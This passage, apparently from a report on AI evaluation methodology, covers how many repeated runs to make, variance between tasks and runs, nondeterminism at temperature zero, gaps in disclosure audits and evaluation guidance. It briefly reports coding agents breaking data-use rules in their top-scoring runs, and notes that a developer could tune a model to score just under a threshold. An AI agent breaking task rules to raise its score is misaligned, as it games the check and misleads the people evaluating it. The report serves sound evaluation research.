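| Exact test | How many tasks only the first model solved, and how many only the second |
| Comparison on one cyber range | Completions and total runs for each model, and the steps completed in every run |
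| Many comparisons | How many the tester made, and which reference model it chose in advance |
| Equivalence | The margin, when the tester set it, and a 90% interval for the difference |

Miller suggests a separate table with one row for each pair of models, listing the difference, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation. *DRBENCHER* (2026) instead prints a grid of McNemar p-values for six models on 268 questions. In that grid, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini Flash, 20.1% to 18.4%, is not significant (p = 0.24). The counts behind the p-values would be more useful, because readers can calculate both the p-value and an interval from them.

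A table of every model's successes on every task is the best thing to publish, and Wang asks benchmark and leaderboard maintainers to release one. The Cybench table from US AISI and UK AISI made the calculations for o1 possible. If the tasks are secret, a tester can number them instead of naming them, and readers can still do the same calculations.

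## How many repeated runs are enough

A tester with a budget for 200 runs could run 40 tasks five times each or 200 tasks once each. Both options cost about the same in computing, but running more tasks usually gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on similar tasks it wasn't tested on. The gain in precision depends on how much the model's results vary between tasks compared with between repeated runs of the same task.

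### More runs or more tasks

Take a test with a between-task variance (B) of 0.16 and a within-task variance (W) of 0.08. The variance formula then gives these standard errors for generalized accuracy:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.6 |
| 40 | Endless | Endless | 6.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

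Doubling the number of tasks reduces the standard error more than any number of repeated runs. Repeated runs can never bring it below √(B ÷ (B + W)) times its single-run value, or 82% of that value here.

These variances are realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, the general assistant benchmark, 64 times with GPT-5. Their results give a B of 0.16 and imply a W of about 0.09.

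Other studies measured the same two variances or published enough data to estimate them. Zhou and colleagues gave each model 99 programming problems five times and calculated both variances. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings. The standard deviation between complete runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

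The last column of the table below shows the most that unlimited repeated runs could narrow a confidence interval for generalized accuracy. Several rows are estimates based on published scores and standard deviations.

| Model and test | Runs per task | Share of variance from runs, W ÷ (B + W) | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Cybench | 10 | 13% | 7% |
| Median model, programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 | 25% | 14% |
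| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 26% | 14% |
| Small coding agent (*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*) | 8 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5, hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 64 | 37% | 21% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 64 | 70% | 45% |

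GPT-4o is an extreme case because it answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. It could reliably answer few of them, so its success rate hardly varied from question to question. For most of the other models, repeated runs can improve precision by about a fifth at most.

Repeated runs may matter more for rankings. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two styles of prompt. In 10 of the 12 rankings based on a single run, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three. No conclusion about statistical significance changed, so the models that swapped places were probably too close to separate. They recommend at least two runs, but the three-run ranking includes the runs they compare with it, which makes agreement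 look better as runs are added. They also report that the standard error fell by only 5% between one run and three, but describe the fall as roughly following a square-root law, which would mean a fall of 42%.

Adding tasks has limits too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how reliably each ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For benchmarks that had tried only a few kinds of agent software, adding any number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. A tester who wants to rank models in general should therefore vary the software and the type of task before writing more tasks of the same type.

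### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, was already an unreliable way to avoid repeated runs in 2024. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with identical settings. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs on some sets.

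Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The order can affect the sum because computers round after each addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which can then change the rest of the output.

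*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. On larger sets it was usually 1 to 2 points. More precise 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

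*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, defends temperature zero on the grounds that scores vary much less when the output can change only where the model's top choices are nearly tied. That is plausible for short answers, but agents make thousands of choices in a row, and Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction in how much their scores varied. For one model, temperature zero moved the typical point at which two runs first differed from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still near the start. It also cut that model's success rate with one kind of agent software from 31.4% to 20.4%.

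Testers who run a model on their own servers can make its output fully repeatable, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier method. Repeatable output helps testers track down faults, but it still gives them only one result per task. If a model would normally solve a task 60% of the time, a tester who gets the same failure a hundred times still can't estimate that rate.

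### When more runs are worth paying for

Both pass@k and pass^k require repeated runs. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so it solved about 37% in some attempts but not others.

Repetition also helps when the claim is only about a fixed set of tasks. In the example with 40 tasks, the standard error for benchmark accuracy falls from 4.5 points with one run per task to 2.0 with five and 1.0 with 20. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified with 80% power takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. At the average length of their runs, running two agents 36 times each would use about 15 billion tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to those 500 tasks. If the agents' true success rates had a correlation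 of 0.9 across tasks, the estimated improvement on new tasks would still have a standard error of about 0.7 points, however many times the runs were repeated.

Reports need to state whether a result is about the tasks tested or about new tasks, because pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error for either. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* succeeded in about 20% of 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks. The standard error is 1.0 percentage points for those tasks and about 3.0 for new ones, but pooling gives 1.75. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) calculates one interval that treats its 26 engineering tasks as fixed and a wider one that accounts for the choice of tasks.

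If a test is a single large task, more runs are the only way to get more data. In *Business Arena* (2026), models run companies in one simulated market, and 35% of the variation in final wealth was between runs of the same model. The estimated reliability of a model's average score was 0.893 with five runs and 0.944 with ten. These figures apply only to that market, so they don't show whether the same models would do well in another.

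Detecting small differences on a single task can take far more than ten runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of an agent with a model, 52 times each. Scores usually varied more between identical runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

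The last reason to repeat is that new tasks can be expensive. A good hacking challenge needs an expert to design it, build it and check that it has no unintended shortcut. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most precise use of a fixed budget:

best number of runs per task = √( (W ÷ B) × (cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run) )

With the variances in the example, five runs per task are best if a new task costs 50 times as much as a run. But a tester who uses the same task on 20 models should divide its cost among them, which lowers the best number to about one. Choosing the wrong number makes little difference. On the programming problems, using five runs when 16 would have been best widened the interval by only 1.3%.

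### Rare successes

A 5% success rate may be worrying if an attacker can keep trying, but a few test runs will probably show no successes. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true success rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p runs.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 5 runs | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of one success |
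|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

A model that fails all ten of its runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval. If it fails all of only five runs, the upper end is 52%.

Rare behaviour can matter for harmless tasks too. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven runs with the highest scores. At that rate, a tester who made three runs would have a 9% chance of seeing at least one violation, and would need 92 runs for a 95% chance. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent's large gain on one problem depended on an unusual idea that it had in only two of four runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 7% to 93%, so four runs are too few to tell whether the idea was a fluke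 or one the agent would usually find.

Testing on many tasks partly makes up for having few runs of each. If a model fails all five runs at each of 20 hard challenges, its average success rate across them is unlikely to be above 3.6%, because that estimate uses all 100 failures. Its success rate on any one challenge could still be as high as 52%. Five runs per task may therefore be enough to show that a model is generally poor at a type of attack, but not to rule out that it could carry out a particular one.

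### Five runs or ten

AISI cut its runs per task from ten to five for newer models on its easier hacking challenges, which was sensible for estimating general ability. In the example with 40 tasks, halving the runs raises the standard error for general ability only from 6.5 to 6.6 points, while the standard error for benchmark accuracy rises from 1.4 to 2.0. The main drawbacks are that five runs are more likely to miss rare successes and are too few to calculate pass@10 with the usual formula.

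Small numbers of runs matter more on The Last Ones, which is a single task. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten of the 15 runs per model ended at 10 million tokens, and no model has finished the task with fewer than 30 million. Only the other five runs per model therefore count as attempts at full completion. None of them succeeded, which is compatible with a true completion rate of up to 52%.

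Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each finished none of their ten long runs, but their true completion rates could be as high as 31%. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 30% of its runs, so the completions alone don't show that it had a new ability. Its higher average number of steps is additional evidence that it was better.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range that a newer version later finished. AISI said this did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

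### What more runs cost

Evaluators usually make few runs because of the expense. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a real obstacle for university groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the end. The price of a run can depend heavily on the agent. In the flight-delay experiment, the same job with the same model cost an estimated $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another. Even at the higher price, 113 runs would have cost about $210.

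Frontier cyber tests are more expensive, though a government could afford some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at Zero Energy used an estimated $50 of computing, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $3,000. Time could be a bigger problem, because 59 runs of 5 hours 18 minutes each would take 13 days one after another, and running them in parallel requires several copies of the network. Running each of a full set of 95 short challenges 59 times would cost about $70,000 for one model, based on the $12.50 per task that Claude Opus 4.5 cost on challenges it always solved, and failed runs usually cost more. It makes sense to save large numbers of runs for the few tasks on which a safety decision depends.

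A stopping rule can reduce the number of runs. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, the tester can stop at the first success or after 59 failures. A model with a 30% success rate would then need 3.3 runs on average, and one with a 5% rate would need 19. However, dividing one success by the number of runs overestimates the success rate, giving an average of 52% for the model whose true rate is 30%. A tester who also wants to estimate the rate can continue until the third success and divide 2 by one less than the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average.

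Testers who compare models must also decide in advance when to stop. If two models perform equally well, a tester who checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as one appears, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. It is safer to start with the pilot that Zhou and colleagues recommend, which uses two or three runs per task to estimate B and W, and then decide whether to spend the rest of the budget on more runs per task or on more tasks.

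Another option is to repeat only the tasks with mixed results. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model passed 15 of 32 checks in all five runs and failed one every time, so all the variation in passes came from the other 16. Skipping the consistent tasks saves money, but a short pilot will often mistake an inconsistent task for a consistent one. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time, and the tester makes eight more runs only if the first two have different results. The tester's estimate will average about 4%, because the first two runs will usually both fail and the testing will end there. The tester could correct this by repeating a random sample of the apparently consistent tasks and giving those results extra weight.

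Partial credit, such as a count of steps completed on a range, can also give more information per run, but partial scores can vary just as much. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while another scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An early mistake can make a model lose most of the later points, so a tester still has to measure how much the scores vary before relying on fewer runs.

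## What published reports leave out and how much to require

Readers can take account of a tester's choice of five runs or ten only if the report mentions it. Most published results leave out even the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organizations in one database, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results came without those settings.

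### What the largest audit counted

Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure against a low standard. An ordinary benchmark result had to include only the temperature and the maximum output length. An agent test result also had to include the agent software, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Since 96.5% lacked at least one required item, at least 93% must have lacked both of these. None of the agent test results included an evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

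The audit's required settings did not include run counts or error bars. A single run with no error estimate would pass if its record gave the temperature and the output limit, so the audit can't show how often reports include the information needed to judge chance error.

Developers' records left out more of the basic settings than outsiders' records did. The database had results from both the developer and someone else for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For those pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

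These figures probably overstate the problem, because they describe a database rather than the original documents. Its records come from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, and a developer may have given the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. McFadyen and colleagues, who read published sources directly, found no token limit in 69% of them. They looked for a different limit from the one in the database, but their result suggests that reading the sources can turn up more than the database holds.

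The same caution applies to the audit's figure for benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. But much of the desired information comes from automatically generated descriptions, and the database had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, those fields were empty however thorough the benchmark's own paper was. Nobody had filled in the field on whether a benchmark is still maintained, which Reuel and colleagues had newly created for voluntary disclosure.

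Even so, a setting that is hard to find is of little use to readers, and a missing label can change what a score means. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The full record shows that this was its accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark.

The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold ignores chance error, so a difference this large doesn't necessarily mean that a score is wrong. On a test of 30 problems with a within-task variance of 0.08, two testers who each made one run per problem would get scores more than 5 points apart about half the time, even under identical conditions. With 500 problems, this would happen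 less than 1% of the time. Readers therefore need the number of tasks and runs to judge whether chance could explain a difference.

### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more demanding standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist calls for measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, and results under alternative test conditions.

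It also covers decisions based on scores. A developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below its CB-2 biology threshold would do poorly on the first requirement, because Mowshowitz could not tell what higher score would have changed the decision.

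STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. That is still useful, because readers can then see that the test is bad. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change probably made the test harder and more realistic, as OpenAI intended, but a reader who knew only the benchmark's name might compare the score with results from the original version.

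Putting the audits together gives a rough picture of what is most often missing:

| Missing item | How often | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and limits for an agent test | 100% of results | Reuel and colleagues' database |
| Maximum output length | 95.6% of results | Reuel and colleagues' database |
| Temperature | 93.9% of results | Reuel and colleagues' database |
| Uncertainty estimate or statistical test for comparisons | 84% of articles | 445 articles reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* |
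| Token limit | 69% of sources | 61 sources checked by McFadyen and colleagues |

The rows come from different kinds of documents, so their order means little. *Measuring what Matters* examined construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) in articles that introduced or used benchmarks. The share it reports, 84%, could be higher or lower in the system cards and government reports that people use to judge frontier models.

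### Gaps in a careful report

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is more informative than most. It gives an error estimate for nearly every score, describes each benchmark and lists which safeguards were on. But it gives no run counts for the capability benchmarks, which makes several of its numbers hard to interpret.

On SMT, a set of 58 mathematics problems, CAISI gives Mythos Preview a score of 95.0 ± 3.5. The errors for the other four models are between 0.7 and 1.3, and CAISI doesn't explain the difference. If Mythos Preview had attempted all 58 problems, the standard error for a score of 95% would be at most 2.9 points, even if every repeated run of a problem had given the same result. CAISI therefore probably graded it on only part of the test. Getting 38 of 40 answers correct would produce 95.0 ± 3.5, but the 40 answers could come from 40 problems attempted once each or ten problems attempted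 four times each.

Mythos Preview has the lowest SMT score of the five models, so a reader could conclude that it is worse at mathematics than GLM-5.2, even though the two models may not have taken the same test. CAISI marked DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated score on the hacking challenges with asterisks and a note, and a similar note here would have prevented that confusion.

For PortBench, its private test of translating software, CAISI reports the "maximum percentage" of hidden checks that a model's program passed, without explaining what the maximum is taken over. It could be the best version of the program within one run, or the best of several runs, in which case the score depends on the number of runs. For a model whose runs average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would average about 48% and the best of five about 52%. The benchmark's description doesn't give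 the number of tasks either, and since PortBench is private, readers can't look it up.

Smaller errors are harder to avoid. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI either misdated the report or changed it later. Reuel and colleagues give the size of their database as 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the text. The o1 report gives both 46% and 36% for the same challenges, which is more serious because it could have changed a reader's view of the model. A dated list of corrections, like the one Anthropic keeps for its system cards, would deal with most of these errors.

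### What the guidance asks for

NIST's main guidance on this subject is AI 800-2, the draft that the Princeton group wanted to change. NIST released it on 30 January 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark covers. Its advice on results for individual tasks is weaker. Princeton University's comment quotes it as advising testers to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In early December, NIST's list of the US centre's news showed no final version, but it did show a new draft on how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

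The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guidance in July. It tells testers to run each task several times and to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. But it asks them to record the number of runs in the "evaluation configuration", a file that readers may never see. It also asks them to keep full logs of every run but not to publish them.

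The guidance doesn't cover agent tests, apart from a note that many of the same practices apply. Agent tests, which include AISI's cyber ranges, raise the hardest questions about run counts and token budgets. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

The network's advice on splitting tasks can also make scores less precise. To stop testers from tuning their prompts on the tasks they later report, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a test of 40 tasks, that would leave about ten for the final score. With the variances from the earlier 40-task example and one run per task, the standard error would double from 7.7 to 15.5 points. The network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set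 matters more. A tester with only 40 tasks would do better to tune on a few of them, or on a different benchmark.

Canada's ISED says in its list that testers should share as much as they can. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. ISED doesn't specifically ask for the number of runs, which is odd because it does ask for confidence intervals, and an interval means something different if the results come from one run of each task or ten.

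| Guidance | Uncertainty | Number of runs | Results for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Treated as a balance between cost and uncertainty | "Consider" reporting them |
| International network | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Document the choice | Keep full logs |
| ISED | Confidence intervals for almost all tests | Not named | Not named |
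| STREAM | Uncertainty measures | State it | One example task and response |

All four are voluntary. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also optional, but it comes closer to a legal requirement because developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The network notes that the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should come from the model's behaviour and not from a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to obtain it again. A developer could hardly show reproducibility without recording how many runs it made. But signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could satisfy the Code without publishing a run count or an error bar.

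### Whether to use a form

A standard form could get the same information from every tester. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form, and ISED points to a report template from CAISI. But ISED warns that rigid requirements can encourage gaming, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the network and industry could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

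Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of forms in general. They argue that filling them in repeats work developers have already done for their system cards, and that developers have rarely adopted such forms. Their own system collects information from existing records and shows readers what is missing, without grading anyone. McCaslin and colleagues think a form would save time for staff writing these reports to tight commercial deadlines, because they would no longer have to decide what to include.

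Both groups have a point, but collecting existing records can't recover a run count that nobody published. For the basic statistics, testing software could automatically print the number of tasks and runs next to every score, since it needs both numbers to run the tests. This would take less work than either group's approach, and people would need to fill in only the parts that require judgment, such as what result would have changed the decision.

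McCaslin and colleagues compare their standard to CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for clinical trials. Many medical journals require authors to follow CONSORT, so an editor can return a paper that omits something important. AI reporting lacks this check because developers publish system cards on their own websites, without needing an outside editor's approval. Disclosure will remain voluntary unless a regulator, a government buyer or a large customer requires it.

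### The case for withholding

Some details of a dangerous-capability test shouldn't be public. ISED points out that tests on chemical, biological or cyber risks may contain detailed instructions for causing harm, and that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it again. It suggests sharing different amounts with different readers. The public would learn how the tester built and checked the questions, and perhaps see artificial examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer could see the weaknesses it needs to fix.

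Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them. ISED thinks holding back a few questions is not enough, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. Testers would have to withhold a large share of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

Neither argument applies to statistics. The phrase "five runs at each of 70 tasks" reveals no instructions or questions. A table with entries such as "Task 17: 3 of 5" doesn't either, provided the tasks are in random order and their numbers don't match a public list. For 95 hacking challenges and four models, such a table would contain 380 small numbers and fit on a page or two.

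One exception is a test with only three tasks on one step of making a pathogen. A table that groups results by step would show where a model is most useful and where an attacker would still need help, so the tester should merge the groups or leave out the labels. A developer that keeps records of the tester's requests already has the questions, and might also be able to match its own model's results to them and learn which answers the tester marked as correct. The main leak is of the questions themselves, during the test. The tester can prevent it by running the model on its own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, or by agreeing with the developer that it won't keep the records.

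Whether decision thresholds should be published is a harder question. A developer that knows exactly which score would trigger a government restriction could train or adjust its model to score just below it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some government thresholds secret, as the United States does with its classified cyber test. The argument is weak when developers set their own thresholds, because they already know them and secrecy only withholds them from outsiders.

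McCaslin and colleagues propose that when details are too sensitive to publish, the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This works well for questions like whether the tasks are realistic, which a qualified person can answer after reading the tasks. It is a poor substitute for an error bar, because readers can't use a statement that the results are "robust" to compare two models.

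Developers also have commercial secrets, and outside testers often depend on their cooperation. NIST describes the US centre's agreements with developers as voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could presumably refuse access next time. A tester may therefore have to leave out details of how a model works or what it costs to run. It has less reason to omit run counts and intervals, which describe its own work. If the developer insists on cuts, the tester can do as METR does and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so that readers can at least see how large the gap is.

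A reasonable minimum would be the number of tasks and runs, a labelled interval, the main test conditions and a table of results by task with neutral labels. The best practical objection to reporting requirements is that they take time. An evaluation may take place in the last days before a release, when extra paperwork takes time from reading transcripts and looking for faults. But reporting the statistics adds almost no work, because the software already has them. The parts of STREAM that take time are the explanations, such as how experts wrote the grading criteria, and most of those can be written once and reused. The amount of explanation required beyond the minimum could follow ISED's principle that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk.

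### Reports that never appear

Requiring better reports does not address evaluations that stay unpublished. The US centre's duties include assessing both American and foreign models. But in NIST's list of the centre's news, every assessment of particular models since June 2025, when it became CAISI, concerns a Chinese developer. The centre kept publishing in the summer of 2026, with reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK) and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

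The centre has tested the American models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but their scores are in the GLM-5.2 report, as comparisons for a Chinese model. Readers who want the US government's measurements of the strongest American systems, including the unexplained 95.0 ± 3.5, therefore have to look in that report's comparison columns.
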